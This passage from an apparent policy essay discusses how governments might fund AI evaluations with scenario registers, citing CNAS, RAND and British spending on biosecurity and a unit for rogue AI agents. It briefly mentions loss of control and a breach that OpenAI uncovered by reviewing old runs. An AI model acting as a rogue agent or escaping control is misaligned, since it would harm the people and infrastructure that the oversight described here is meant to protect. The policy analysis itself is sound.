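Both proposals show what the money would buy, which makes them more useful than a round number. But neither starts from scenarios, so they don't show which responses would depend on each group of staff. CNAS separately recommends contingency plans for AI risk scenarios. If officials wrote those plans first, they could check whether ten people monitoring Chinese influence would inform as many decisions as ten biologists, and whether the general scientists would have time to test for loss of control.

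RAND recommends that governments build the capacity to evaluate frontier AI systems independently instead of relying on AI companies' own reports, but it doesn't estimate the cost. The value formula gives governments a reason to pay extra for independence, because a company that would lose sales if a trigger fired has an incentive to report a lower result, and officials who know this may hesitate to act on anything it reports.

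### Whether a register has ever decided the money

There is no documented case of a government basing an AI funding decision on a scenario register. The British package looks like the closest example, because its spending matches several obvious scenarios. It includes £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. The science department's internal AI risk register may have influenced these choices, but ministers have not said so.

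Other influences are easier to see. The unit for rogue agents came a few weeks after Australia and the public learned of the Medicare breach. The industry group techUK had asked for more AISI funding and called the increase "a welcome win" in its *Budget Bytes* (2026). Neither fact makes the spending wrong, but they suggest that without a register, funding tends to follow recent incidents and successful lobbying.

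### Keeping money for dangers that nobody listed

A register could also misdirect money. If ministers fund evaluations by their link to an entry, testers have a reason to study only listed scenarios. Similarly, American emergency responders complained that grants after 2001 focused too heavily on terrorism. The formula makes this worse because planners can't estimate the chance of a scenario that nobody has thought of. Open-ended testing would therefore score zero and lose to every listed test, even those based on doubtful figures.

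A government can answer this objection by reserving part of the budget before it ranks anything. With £10 million, it might put £8 million into tests tied to triggers and give £2 million to people who explore new models without a set target. This exploration can be useful, since OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by reviewing old runs, and a test designed around a listed scenario would probably have missed it.

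There is no good evidence that 20% is the right share, but a government could adjust it with experience. At the end of each year, officials would list the surprises and record whether each was found through a test tied to a trigger, open-ended testing or an incident. If open-ended testing found a larger share of the surprises than its share of the budget, it should get more money the next year. If incidents revealed most of the surprises, officials would need to look for gaps in both kinds of testing.

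Cuts to the reserved money would be easy to justify, because a team that explores freely may go a year without finding anything. Ministers could protect it by fixing the share for three years and letting people who did not write the register decide how to spend the money.
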